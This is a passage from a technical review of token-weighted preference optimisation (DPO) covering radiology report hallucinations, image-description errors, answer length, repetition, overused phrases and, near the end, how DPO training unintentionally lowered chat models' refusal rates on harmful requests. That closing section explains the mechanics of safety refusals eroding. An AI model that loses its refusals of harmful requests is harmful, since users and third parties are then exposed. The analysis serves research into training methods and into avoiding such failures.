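A radiologist or a trainee radiologist also reviewed 33 studies, without knowing which model had produced each report, and looked for errors likely to affect the patient's care. Such errors appeared in 64 per cent of reports from the original model and in 64, 85 and 70 per cent of those from the models with a γ of 1, 0.5 and 0. The rise from 64 to 85 per cent represents seven more reports, 28 instead of 21. By a standard calculation, the 95 per cent interval is 47 to 78 per cent for the lower figure and 69 to 93 per cent for the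 higher one. The review supports the automatic scores but would be weak evidence alone. Most of the original model's reports already contained a serious error, so "retained performance" here means performance that stayed poor.

### The supervised control

Supervised fine-tuning made the model much more accurate but hardly reduced the invented comparisons, and it slightly increased the share of reports containing one. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that better data could not have solved the problem without the DPO loss.

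The fine-tuned model made comparisons about as often as the reports it was trained on. Even after editing, those reports had 23,169 lines with a comparison term, or 1.17 per report. A model that imitated them perfectly would have scored about 1.2 on the researchers' measure, and the fine-tuned model scored 1.28. Imitating fully cleaned reports might have worked much better, but the experiment did not test this.

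DPO still worked with the same flawed edits because it learns from the difference between two reports. The originals averaged 2.95 lines with a comparison term and the edited versions 1.17, so in most pairs the chosen, edited report still had fewer of these lines. Training can push the number below that of the chosen reports, which is how all three DPO models ended with fewer than half a line per report.

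### Possible reasons for the result at 0.5

The value of γ matters only because some untouched lines have different contexts in the two reports. Any damage to these lines should be greatest at a γ of 1, where the loss has the strongest effect on them. But the model with a γ of 1 was about as accurate as the one with a γ of 0, so the different contexts are a poor explanation for the drop in accuracy at 0.5.

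The flaws in GPT-4's editing don't explain it either. Rewritten lines that still contain a comparison have full weight at every γ. The comparisons GPT-4 overlooked are in untouched lines, which lose weight steadily as γ falls. These errors probably limited suppression in all three models, as the researchers suspect, but there is no obvious reason why they would affect the middle one differently.

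Chance is harder to rule out because Banerjee and colleagues appear to have trained one model for each weight. Their confidence intervals come from resampling the test reports, so they measure how much a model's score might change with other patients. A second training run with the same γ but a different order of examples might also have given a different score, and the intervals do not include that variation.

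### Choosing a checkpoint by average rank

The three models tested may also come from different stages of training. Banerjee and colleagues trained each for 12,000 steps of 16 pairs, or almost ten passes through the data, and saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model) every 2,000 steps. They ranked the checkpoints on 915 validation studies, once by RadCliQ and once by the number of lines with comparisons, and tested the one with the best average rank. They do not report which checkpoint they selected for each weight.

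Average rank ignores the size of a difference. Suppose one checkpoint averages 0.30 lines with a RadCliQ of 1.40, and another averages 0.31 lines with a RadCliQ of 1.30. Most people would choose the second, because it is clearly more accurate and its suppression is almost as good. But each checkpoint ranks first on one measure, so their average ranks are tied.

The rule is least useful when suppression and accuracy conflict. If each successive checkpoint suppresses more comparisons but is less accurate, all six have an average rank of 3.5. Small chance differences in the validation scores then determine whether the researchers test an early or a late checkpoint.

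In the final test, a weight of 0.5 gave the fewest comparisons with earlier scans, followed by 0 and then 1. The order was reversed for RadCliQ, with 1 best and 0.5 worst, against both the original and the edited reports. All three weights have an average rank of 2, so the rule used to pick the checkpoints could not have decided between them.

γ may therefore have made little difference, and the three models may lie at different points along roughly the same trade-off between suppression and accuracy. The model with a γ of 0.5 would then have the fewest comparisons and the lowest accuracy simply because it had moved furthest from the reference model. Results for every saved checkpoint would settle this by showing whether the other two models passed through a similar state.

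### Weighted corrections in image descriptions

The idea of giving more weight to corrected passages is older than the X-ray experiment. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, wanted to stop a model from describing objects and details that were not in a picture. They collected about 1,400 of its responses and had people correct the mistakes. The responses averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. These corrections probably left fewer errors than GPT-4's edits of the X-ray reports.

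Their loss replaces the log-probability of a response with a weighted average:

(1/N) [sum over unchanged tokens + γ × sum over corrected tokens], where N = (number of unchanged tokens) + γ × (number of corrected tokens)

Here γ multiplies the corrected tokens, and Yu and colleagues set it to 5. This gives the same ratio between the two kinds of token as a γ of 0.2 in the X-ray experiment, so it too is an intermediate weight. Because of the division by N, raising γ also lowers the weight of the unchanged tokens. In a response of 64 tokens with 10 corrected, raising γ from 1 to 5 increases N from 64 to 104. Each corrected token then has about three times its previous weight, and each unchanged token about 40 per cent less.

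Dividing by N also makes the margin far smaller than in ordinary DPO with the same beta, which Yu and colleagues set to 0.5. In the 64-token example, an unchanged token's log-ratio is multiplied by about 0.005 instead of 0.5. The model therefore has to move much further from the reference model before such a pair loses its influence on training.

Yu and colleagues compared their weighted loss with ordinary DPO on 146 questions and image descriptions that people checked for errors. The share of responses with an invented detail was 55.5 per cent with the weights and 57.5 per cent without, a difference of three responses. The weighted model made fewer mistakes about position but more about number. Both models scored 80.0 on a general test of questions about images. This intermediate weight did no visible harm, but its benefit over ordinary DPO was too small to be certain. Most of the improvement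 over the original model did not come from the weights. Fine-tuning on ordinary questions about images, without any preference pairs, had already reduced the share from 74.7 to 65.1 per cent.

The comparison has only two settings, so it doesn't show the shape of the curve between them. *CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a sweep. It used preference data from the same project and added three new terms to ordinary DPO, including a loss based on these weighted segments, then varied the weight on that loss. The best weight was 1 for one model and 3 for another, so a weight tuned on one model may not suit the next. Fu and colleagues chose these weights on AMBER, a benchmark they also used to report their final results, which probably inflates those results somewhat.

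On AMBER, the full method cut the second model's share of responses with invented content from 48.6 to 24.5 per cent, while ordinary DPO cut it to 38.9 per cent. The full method also reduced the share of real objects that the model mentioned from 61.0 to 57.8 per cent, whereas ordinary DPO left that share unchanged.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) reports results for four different weights on a loss term that uses a partly masked copy of the image. The results show that testing only three settings can be misleading. The term is unlike a token weight, but the experiment likewise tests how far to increase the weight on one part of a loss.

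| Weight on the term | Invented content on AMBER | Real objects mentioned | Repetition | Invented objects on Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.3% | 46.2% | 0.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.2 | 11.6% | 47.9% | 0.6% | 13.0% |
| 0.5 | 11.1% | 44.3% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| 1.0 | 9.3% | 43.5% | 20.8% | 9.7% |

On AMBER, invented content falls steadily as the weight rises. On Object HalBench, another test of invented objects, 0.2 gives the lowest rate of the first three settings, but the fourth gives a much lower one, so 0.2 does not appear to be a special value. The apparent dip at 0.2 probably amounts to five responses, as Object HalBench usually has 300 images.

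The model with the strongest suppression in this sweep mentioned the fewest real objects and repeated itself a great deal. *Beyond Saying Less* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own fresh responses. When each whole response received a single reward, the model learnt to avoid invented objects by mentioning fewer objects of any kind. Three such methods lowered its combined score for accuracy and coverage from 73.2 to between 51.8 and 66.5. Long and colleagues instead rewarded each part of a sentence separately, with a penalty for any invented object and a smaller one for mentioning no objects. This raised the score to 79.6.

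An X-ray model could also invent fewer comparisons just by writing shorter reports. Banerjee and colleagues do not give the lengths of their generated reports. The model with a γ of 0.5 had the lowest scores on BLEU, a measure of shared wording that penalises short texts, but different wording would also lower BLEU.

### What a finer sweep would need

Testing more values of γ would help only with several training runs at each, such as five runs at each of seven values between 0 and 1, or 35 in total. If the average number of comparisons at 0.4 and 0.6 also fell below the averages at 0 and 1, the advantage of intermediate values would be real. If repeated runs at 0.5 gave anything from 0.25 to 0.45 lines per report, the published difference would look like chance.

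Researchers would also have to plot suppression against accuracy at every checkpoint, rather than for one selected model per weight. A weight is useful if it gives higher accuracy than ordinary DPO at the same level of suppression. To choose a final model, researchers could decide beforehand how much accuracy they are willing to lose, then take the checkpoint with the strongest suppression within that limit. Li and colleagues state a strict version of this rule, which accepts no loss of accuracy. If accuracy is measured by RadCliQ against the original reports, the strict version would have ruled out the model with a γ of 0.5 and accepted the other two.

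A further control would separate the effect of choosing lines from the effect of overall training strength. Slightly more than half of the lines were untouched, so a γ of 0.5 reduces the total weight on the text by roughly 30 per cent. Lowering beta from 0.1 to about 0.07 in ordinary DPO gives a similar reduction without favouring any line. If both models behaved alike, distinguishing relevant from irrelevant lines would have contributed little.

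Measuring report length and the number of correct findings would also show whether a model had merely become terse, and better editing would remove the leftover comparisons from the chosen responses. The most expensive part would be a larger blinded review. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in serious errors from 64 to 74 per cent, reviewers would need about 330 reports from each model, or somewhat fewer if all the models reported on the same patients.

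### Suppressing the same comparisons by other means

A model that has learnt never to compare scans will be less useful when someone supplies an earlier one. Li and colleagues raise this objection to retraining on cleaned reports, and it applies equally to DPO on pairs where the report without comparisons is always preferred. Banerjee and colleagues did not test their models with real earlier scans.

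Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, reduced the problem by including earlier scans and reports in the training data where these existed, so that the model could learn to make comparisons when it had something to compare. When tested without any such history, the model used comparison terms in 10.7 per cent of its descriptions of findings, against 22.9 per cent for a model trained on single images. In the summaries that close a report, the figures were 25.8 and 43.8 per cent. These reductions of roughly a half are similar to the fall in affected reports with ordinary DPO, although the keyword lists and models differ.

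Accuracy without the history changed little. On the main test set, a score for clinical content went from 40.2 to 40.6 for findings and from 52.7 to 51.6 for summaries. With the history supplied, the same model scored 43.4 and 57.1. At least for developers with access to patients' earlier scans, there is therefore a way to get much of the suppression that DPO achieved without teaching the model to avoid comparisons altogether.

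Li and colleagues changed the model's activations while it was writing, without changing its parameters. They recorded activations for pairs of reports with and without comparisons to earlier scans, used the differences to estimate a direction associated with comparing, and then pushed the activations the opposite way. A hospital could switch off the adjustment whenever an earlier scan was available. The strength of the push plays a similar role to a loss or token weight, and they tried a range of values.

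With the BiomedGPT model and a push of strength 0.3, the average number of sentences with an invented comparison fell from 0.22 to 0.16 per report. Agreement with the radiologists' reports on 14 diagnostic labels rose from 0.22 to 0.32. But the measures of suppression were inconsistent. A classifier's estimate of how likely the text was to contain a comparison fell from 0.237 to 0.189, while the share of words belonging to comparison phrases barely fell, from 0.81 to 0.79 per cent. Applying the push to every layer nearly halved that share but hardly changed the classifier's estimate.

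The best strength also varied, from 0.1 on one collection of X-rays to 0.5 on another. On the second collection, the share of words in comparison phrases rose, which breaks the researchers' rule for accepting a setting. The method failed on a smaller model, where the classifier's estimate went up. It had no effect on a third model, LLaVA-Med, and Li and colleagues attribute this to how that model processes images. A simpler explanation is that LLaVA-Med produced no comparison phrases in the first place.

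Some of BiomedGPT's gains may have come from shorter outputs. In one published example, the original output compared the scan with an earlier one and mentioned fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart and pacemaker leads. After the intervention, the full output was "mild pulmonary edema with bilateral pleural effusions". This left out the invented comparisons, but also the enlarged heart and the pacemaker. The radiologist's summary didn't mention the heart or the pacemaker either, so the shorter output scored better.

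## Long answers, repetition and stock phrases

An X-ray model may gain accuracy by writing less, but ordinary DPO more often makes a model's answers longer. Excess length, repetition and stock phrases are harder to label than an invented scan, because a long answer or a common word is often fine in itself. Researchers have therefore mostly based their weights on a token's position, type or current probability, without asking anyone to judge which passages are at fault.

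### Why DPO lengthens answers

DPO adds up the log-ratios of all the tokens in a response, so a long response contributes more terms to the margin than a short one. If training makes every token 1 per cent more likely, the log-ratio rises by about 3 for a 300-token response and by about 1 for a 100-token response. When the chosen response is the longer one, training can therefore widen the margin by making each of its tokens slightly more likely, including those past the point where the rejected response ended. Preference data often contains many such pairs, because the reward models used to label it tend to score longer answers higher.

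Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that the loss itself also contributes to long answers. They differentiate it with respect to the probabilities of the two responses, and find that the ratio of the chosen response's derivative to the rejected one's is π(y⁻|x)/π(y⁺|x). A long response usually has a far lower probability than a short one, so by this argument the loss is more sensitive to the longer response. But training changes the model's parameters, and a parameter's effect on a probability equals the probability times its effect on the log-probability. That factor cancels the ratio exactly, leaving the same multiplier, βσ(−m), for both responses. A sounder explanation is that a longer response's log-probability has more terms, one for each token.

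When the rejected response is longer, training makes its extra tokens less likely. Liu and colleagues point out that this does not necessarily restore the balance, because the probability can go to other long answers rather than to the short chosen one.

### Discounting the extra tokens

LD-DPO takes the length of the shorter response and multiplies the log-probability of every token beyond that length by α, a number between 0 and 1. If the chosen response has 120 tokens and the rejected one has 80, the last 40 tokens of the chosen response have a weight of α and all the others have a weight of 1. An α of 1 gives ordinary DPO, and an α of 0 ignores the extra tokens. Because the weight depends only on position, LD-DPO discounts a useful final paragraph as much as padding.

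The discount may also change the weight on the whole pair. *Exploring the Potential of Offline RL for Reasoning in LLMs* (Tian, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives a loss that applies α to the trained model's probabilities but not to the reference model's, so the margin no longer starts at zero. Suppose the longer response has 100 extra tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5, α is 0.5 and beta is 0.1. If the longer response is the chosen one, the margin starts at 2.5 and the built-in weight at 0.08. If it is the rejected one, they start at −2.5 and 0.92. Pairs in which the shorter response was chosen would then start with about twelve times the weight of the others, which alone would teach the model to write shorter responses.

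Liu and colleagues trained six models for one epoch on about 60,000 pairs, with a beta of 0.1, and varied α in steps of 0.1. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, answers became much shorter as α fell from 1 to 0.5 but hardly any shorter below that. Answer quality peaked at 0.5, whereas in the X-ray experiment the intermediate weight gave the least accurate reports.

The next table shows AlpacaEval 2 results for the three models that had already been through instruction training. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, and a judge model compares each answer with one from an older version of GPT-4. The win rate is corrected for length.

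| Model | Best α | Tokens per answer: before, DPO, LD-DPO | Win rate: before, DPO, LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 0.3 | 452, 487, 449 | 23.5%, 25.5%, 28.2% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.5 | 326, 393, 308 | 38.3%, 40.2%, 44.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.6 | 373, 437, 356 | 34.1%, 35.6%, 40.9% |

For the base versions of the same models, the best α was about 0.1 to 0.2 lower. Liu and colleagues infer that more capable models need less discounting, though three model families are limited evidence for that. On this benchmark, all six models gave slightly shorter answers after LD-DPO than before training. Their average scores on eight tests of knowledge and reasoning rose by 0.1 to 1.2 points.

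The improvement in quality is less certain. Liu and colleagues report LD-DPO at its best α, apparently chosen on the same benchmarks, but list only one setting for each competing method. On Arena-Hard, where the win rate has no correction for length, LD-DPO scored 31.2 per cent with Qwen2-7B and ordinary DPO scored 23.4, but the two methods differed by less than half a percentage point with the other two models. The judge favours long answers, so matching DPO with shorter ones is still a reasonable result.

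A further test with Llama3-8B-Instruct applied the discount to only one side of each pair. Discounting only chosen responses shortened AlpacaEval answers by 41 tokens compared with ordinary DPO, discounting only rejected responses shortened them by 42, and discounting both shortened them by 85. The result for rejected responses is surprising, because discounting long ones weakens the downward push on their extra tokens. It makes sense if the discount does not apply to the reference model, because it then increases the weight DPO gives to pairs in which the shorter response won.

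Another remedy is to divide each response's log-probability by its length. Huang and colleagues added this to their attention-based token weights and raised beta to 2 to compensate, but scores on the conversation benchmarks Arena-Hard and MT-Bench fell considerably.

Tian and colleagues tried LD-DPO on a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, using an α of 0.3 chosen in preliminary experiments. Answers averaged 6,273 tokens before training, 7,839 after ordinary DPO and 7,445 after LD-DPO, so LD-DPO removed only a quarter of the added length. It did more to preserve performance. Ordinary DPO cut the model's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 72.8 to 59.7, while LD-DPO raised it to 74.5. Tian and colleagues think verbosity probably caused the drop, but the DPO model's answers on that test were only 4 per cent longer than the LD-DPO model's, which hardly explains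 a gap of 15 points. On the other four benchmarks, LD-DPO was ahead by an average of 1.3 points.

### A DPO term that restrains shortening

*CLORE* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) combined DPO with reinforcement learning to make solutions to mathematics problems more concise. After the model solved a problem correctly, a second model deleted repetitive or garbled passages and anything superfluous after the answer. Reinforcement learning then trained the model towards the edited solution, and a DPO term without a reference model compared the edited solution with the original. The DPO term had a weight λ, so every pair had the same loss weight relative to the reinforcement learning.

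Wu and colleagues describe the edited solution as the preferred one, but their printed loss uses the original solution as the chosen response. Their analysis of the gradient confirms that this term pulls the model back towards the unedited text, which limits shortening.

They tested three values of λ, the weight on the DPO term, with a seven-billion-parameter model. Without the term, solutions were shortest, but accuracy was lower on most benchmarks. A weight of 0.05 gave the best balance, while 0.2 kept solutions longer without consistently improving accuracy. These results fit the printed loss, because if the term had favoured the edited solutions, removing it should have made the model's solutions longer. Raising λ to get more concise answers would therefore make them longer.

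In the main experiments with the same model, adding the whole method to GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, shortened solutions by 15 to 29 per cent on five benchmarks. Accuracy rose on three and fell on two, by at most 2.1 points in either direction. These results combine the effects of the editing and the DPO term, so they do not isolate the effect of λ.

### Repeated endings and abrupt stops in Llama 3

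Conversations that a language model processes contain special formatting tokens. Header tokens mark who is sending a message and to whom, and termination tokens mark where it ends. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it built those models, reports that including these tokens in the DPO loss could make a model repeat itself at the end of an answer or produce a termination token abruptly. The developers gave the formatting tokens a weight of zero in both the preferred and rejected responses.

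They attribute this to contradictory training on tokens that appear in both responses. In the egg example, both answers end with the same termination token. DPO raises its probability after the good answer and lowers it after the answer that mentions an imaginary conversation, although both answers should stop there. As with the shared advice about boiling the egg, the increase and decrease do not cancel exactly. The model may fail to stop and start repeating itself if the decrease is larger, or stop too soon if the increase is larger.

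The mask matters only after the responses diverge, so it affects only termination tokens and headers in the middle of a response, which occur, for example, when a model sends a message to a search tool before answering. An intermediate weight would shrink the two opposing pushes in the same proportion, so they would still conflict. The report describes no test of an intermediate weight.

With these tokens masked, the DPO loss no longer directly trains the model when to stop. The developers also added a term, with a coefficient of 0.2, that directly raises the log-probability of chosen responses. They write that this term preserves the desired formatting and prevents likelihood displacement. The report presents the conflict between common tokens as a hypothesis. It gives no figures for training without the mask or without the added term, so readers cannot tell how much each contributed.

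*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the idea from formatting to ordinary vocabulary. It removes a small set of very frequent tokens from the DPO score but keeps them as context, and reports better results on several alignment benchmarks for two models, with seven and eight billion parameters. This suggests that the conflict is not limited to formatting, though better benchmark scores are only indirect evidence about repetition.

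Reducing repetition does not always require weighting the preference pairs. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) paired looping responses with loop-free ones and reports a significant reduction in repetition after unweighted DPO on about 7,000 pairs. The Llama 3 mask addresses repetition that DPO itself introduces.

### Training on a single token to remove stock phrases

Language models overuse certain words and phrases, which users often call "slop". In 2,000 pieces of fiction by Gemma-3-12B, the name "Elara" appeared about 85,000 times as often as in human writing. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds such patterns by comparing a model's output with human text, then trains the model to avoid them.

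Their training method, final token preference optimisation (FTPO), uses unusual preference pairs. When the model begins a banned phrase, the system cuts the text just before it. The first token of the phrase becomes the rejected response, and several plausible alternatives become the chosen ones. After "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token might be "Elara" and the chosen tokens "Nadia", "Freya" and other names. Nothing follows the rejected token, so training cannot penalise harmless text after it.

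Before a model produces a token it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. FTPO looks at the gap between the logit of a chosen token and that of the rejected one. A gap of 2 means that the chosen token is 7.4 times as likely. The loss for each chosen token is log(1 + e^(m − gap)), where m is the gap that training aims for, and this loss has the weight

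w = clamp((m − gap)/m, 0, 1)

The clamp replaces negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1. With the default m of 2, a chosen token that leads by 0.5 has a weight of (2 − 0.5)/2, or 0.75, and one that leads by 2 or more has a weight of 0. The next table shows four alternatives to the same banned token.

| Gap | Weight | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 37.5% |
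| 1.5 | 0.25 | 12.5% |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0% |

The last column matters because the loss is a weighted average, divided by the sum of the weights. The weights therefore direct training towards the alternatives that are furthest behind, but they do not gradually reduce the pair's overall push. That push stays substantial until every alternative leads by m, and then stops.

DPO can train on the same pairs, with one chosen token each, but it stops at a different point. Its built-in weight depends on how far the logit gap between the two tokens has moved from its value in the reference model, while the FTPO weight depends on the gap itself. Suppose the banned token starts 3 logits ahead, which makes it 20 times as likely as the alternative. With a beta of 1, DPO's weight falls to 0.1 after the gap has moved by 2.2, when the banned token is still more than twice as likely. With a beta of 0.1, the gap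 must move by 22 before the weight falls to 0.1, which is far more than suppression requires. FTPO stops after a movement of 5, and would stop sooner for a pair whose tokens started closer together.

FTPO also has two regularisers, which penalise changes from the reference model. The first applies to the chosen and rejected tokens, whose logits can move by up to 0.5 in either direction without penalty. Beyond that, it penalises the square of the excess, with a coefficient of 0.05. The second penalises the square of any movement in the logits of the rest of the vocabulary, with a coefficient of 0.4. Paech and colleagues penalise logit changes instead of using KL divergence because lowering one token's probability raises others, so a KL penalty would also act on tokens unrelated to the banned phrase.

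### Suppression and writing quality

Paech and colleagues compared the two methods on Gemma-3-12B with lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 banned patterns. For both methods, they stopped training when the model favoured the chosen token in 85 per cent of pairs, and they used a beta of 0.1 for DPO. GPT-5 scored writing quality. MMLU tests general knowledge, GSM8K tests school mathematics, and the diversity score measures the variety of words and phrases, with the original model set at 100.

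| Model | Suppression | Writing quality | MMLU | GSM8K | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 67.8 | 59.0% | 88.8% | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92.4% | 68.9 | 55.9% | 87.6% | 101.1 |
| FTPO, 4,000 | 90.2% | 67.3 | 56.5% | 88.0% | 97.7 |
| FTPO, 8,000 | 83.4% | 67.5 | 59.2% | 88.9% | 95.1 |
| DPO, 2,000 | 82.0% | 63.0 | 54.1% | 84.7% | 91.0 |
| DPO, 4,000 | 80.6% | 58.2 | 54.9% | 86.1% | 81.9 |
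| DPO, 8,000 | 81.4% | 54.6 | 57.1% | 86.4% | 73.9 |

The comparison is clearest with the longest list, where FTPO and DPO achieved similar suppression but FTPO scored 13 points higher on writing quality and 21 points higher on diversity. With the shortest list, however, FTPO lowered the model's MMLU score by 3 points. On a separate test of stories of about 30,000 tokens, training with that list reduced the model's score from 51.3 to 47.5 with FTPO and to 36.6 with DPO.

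FTPO also worked on Mistral-Small, where it suppressed 89 per cent of banned patterns without reducing writing quality. Llama-3.3-70B was more prone to damage, so Paech and colleagues trained only its output layer, which limited suppression to 66 per cent.

In a separate experiment with 1,000 banned patterns, Paech and colleagues tried DPO with betas of 0.01, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and the best choice was 1 rather than 0.1. At 1, DPO reduced writing quality by less than 1 per cent but suppressed only 74.7 per cent of the patterns. Lower betas damaged quality markedly. FTPO suppressed 94.4 per cent on the same data, about 20 percentage points more than the best-tuned DPO, also with a quality loss of less than 1 per cent. This fits the difference in when the two methods stop, because DPO with a large beta leaves some banned tokens more likely than their alternatives, while a small beta keeps training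 against them long after they have become less likely.

The stopping rule also put DPO at a disadvantage. In another experiment, DPO's writing quality fell sharply once the model favoured the chosen token in more than about 40 per cent of pairs, whereas FTPO could train to nearly 100 per cent with little damage. Stopping both at 85 per cent therefore meant measuring DPO well after its quality had begun to fall. Measuring suppression and quality at every checkpoint, as in the X-ray experiment, would give a fairer comparison.

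### Separating the weight from the regularisers

Paech and colleagues also trained Gemma-3-12B with parts of FTPO altered, stopping when the model favoured the chosen token in 95 per cent of pairs. The last three columns show the average change in logits from the reference model.

| Setting | Suppression | Writing quality | Chosen | Rejected | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 84.5% | 67.9 | +1.23 | −3.93 | −0.26 |
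| m raised from 2 to 16 | 98.2% | 19.6 | +1.48 | −7.02 | −0.35 |
| No penalty on chosen and rejected tokens | 94.5% | 39.7 | −2.91 | −8.31 | −3.17 |
| That penalty made eight times stronger | 55.9% | 69.7 | +1.18 | −1.50 | +0.07 |

Raising m to 16 effectively disabled the self-cancelling weight, and the model collapsed into repeating single words even though both regularisers remained. But it also raised the target gap to 16, which makes the chosen token almost nine million times as likely as the rejected one. The run therefore doesn't show how much of the collapse came from disabling the weight. A cleaner test would keep the target at 2 and fix w at 1. The loss gradient would still shrink as the gap grew, from 0.5 at a gap of 2 to about 0.05 at a gap of 5, so the self-cancelling weight may contribute less than this collapse suggests.

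The gap between the logits of chosen and rejected tokens grew by 5.2 in the default run and by 8.5 with the larger m, so the weight and its target mainly limit how far the two separate. Without the penalty on chosen and rejected tokens, the gap grew by 5.4, almost the same as in the default run, but writing quality was 28 points lower. The penalty evidently prevents damage that limiting the gap does not. All the logits also drifted downwards in the run without the penalty. Lowering every logit by the same amount does not change the probabilities, but such a large drift suggests that training altered the model far more than the task required.

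Making the penalty eight times stronger protected quality but reduced suppression by nearly 30 points, and the model never reached the 95 per cent target. The default strength, which lies between the two extremes tested, worked better than either. Paech and colleagues do not report a run without the penalty on the rest of the vocabulary, or one that adds both regularisers to ordinary DPO. The second run would show most directly how much of FTPO's advantage comes from its preference loss.

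### Suppression without training, and later use

The system can also suppress phrases while a model is writing. When it detects a banned phrase, it goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and chooses again. It multiplies the probability by 10^(−10s), where s is a strength between 0 and 1. At full strength this removed every banned phrase without lowering writing quality, but it slowed generation by 69 to 96 per cent, depending on the length of the list. At a strength of 0.4 it removed 90 per cent of the phrases in ordinary writing and still allowed one when the user explicitly asked for it. Developers often want this, because a model may need a banned word such as "tapestry" for an essay on weaving.

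All the quality scores in these experiments come from language models, and Paech and colleagues call for human raters to check them. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), which deals with overused names, cites FTPO's figures of about 90 per cent suppression and under 1 per cent loss of quality without replicating them. It also notes a practical drawback, which is that developers need access to the model's parameters and must repeat the training for every new version.

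## Refusing harmful requests

When training makes one refusal less likely, an answer to a harmful request may replace it, whereas it rarely matters which name replaces an overused one. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used ordinary DPO to train two chat models to refuse harmful requests, but both models refused less often afterwards. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar falls on prompts left out of training.

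The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model classified them as refusals or non-refusals. If only one was a refusal, it became the chosen response. Otherwise a reward model picked the better of the two. Both models already refused most of the requests, so more than 70 per cent of the pairs contained two refusals, and training mostly taught the models to prefer one refusal to another. The models refused fewer requests after training, but this was not a trade-off for greater helpfulness, because Razin and colleagues made no attempt to keep the models helpful.

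### How training on "No" can produce "Yes"

The same thing happens with single-word responses. In each run, Razin and colleagues trained a model on one prompt, which asked whether it agreed with a statement, with one word as the chosen response and another as the rejected one. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small language model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", probability shifted towards "Maybe", "No" and "Never".

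These are cases of likelihood displacement, which can also be harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but that probability moved to variants such as "yes". Razin and colleagues call displacement catastrophic when the probability moves to much worse responses.

This happens because of how a model scores tokens. The model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding, and has another list, called an unembedding, for each token in its vocabulary. A token's score, or logit, is the inner product of the hidden embedding and that token's unembedding. The gap between the logits of "No" and "Never" therefore grows fastest when the hidden embedding moves in the direction of the unembedding of "No" minus that of "Never". This movement also changes the logits of all other tokens.

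In a made-up example, each word has two numbers, the first for how negative it is and the second for how mild. "No" is (3, 1) and "Never" is (4, 0), so the hidden embedding moves in the direction (−1, 1), towards milder, less negative words. The table shows the effect of moving it by half that amount.

| Word | Unembedding | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
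| No | (3, 1) | −1 | 80% | 28% |
| Never | (4, 0) | −2 | 10% | 1% |
| Yes | (−3, 1) | +2 | 10% | 71% |

"No" has become more likely relative to "Never", as DPO requires, and the loss has fallen, but "Yes" is now the most likely answer. With a beta of 0.1, the margin is only 0.1, so the built-in weight has barely moved from 0.5 and training continues in the same direction. If the two words had opposite meanings, the difference between them would point towards the meaning of the chosen word, and its near-synonyms would become more likely instead.

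### Where the lost probability goes

Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland offer another account in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*. When an update lowers the probability of one response, the probability moves towards the alternatives the model already favours, because a gradient step against one token raises every other token's logit in proportion to that other token's current probability.

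Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 60, 30, 9 and 1 per cent, and the last is the rejected one. A step of size 1 against the rejected token raises the other three logits by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.09. The new probabilities are about 68, 25, 6 and 0.2 per cent. The most likely token gains about 8 percentage points. Less than 1 point of that comes from the rejected token, and the rest comes from the two middle tokens.

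Squeezing alone can't explain the single-word experiments. In those experiments, the chosen and rejected words follow the same text, so the upward push on the chosen word changes the other logits by exactly the opposite amounts to the downward push on the rejected word. If each logit could move independently, these changes would cancel and the chosen word would always gain. In longer responses, they stop cancelling after the first word where the two responses differ. Squeezing alone would also often lead a model that already refuses most requests to another refusal, so the unembeddings are a better explanation for the switch to harmful answers.

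The DPO loss does little to prevent such outcomes. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, considered a model that can set the probability of each response separately, and data in which no response appears in more than one pair. Any solution then minimises the loss if the total probability of the rejected responses approaches zero and the probability of each chosen response stays above zero. A chosen response's probability can be as low as one in a billion, with nearly all the remaining probability on responses that appear nowhere in the data. Beta affects how fast training approaches such a solution but doesn't rule any of them out. Weighting the pairs doesn't either, as long as the weights are positive, because minimising the weighted loss still requires every pair's loss to approach zero.

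A bag-of-words model, which draws each token independently from one distribution, shows how this can start. If the chosen response is "sorry no no" and the rejected one is "no no no", DPO raises the logit of "sorry" and lowers that of "no" by the same amount, because the chosen response has one more "sorry" and one fewer "no". If both words start with a probability of 0.1 and their logits each move by 0.5, the rejected response becomes 79 per cent less likely. The chosen response also becomes 44 per cent less likely, because it still contains two copies of "no". "Sorry sorry sorry", which is neither the chosen nor the rejected response, becomes four times as likely. The effect is weaker in a real language model, which takes account of the preceding words, but similar contexts still share most of their parameters.

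### Finding and dropping the pairs responsible

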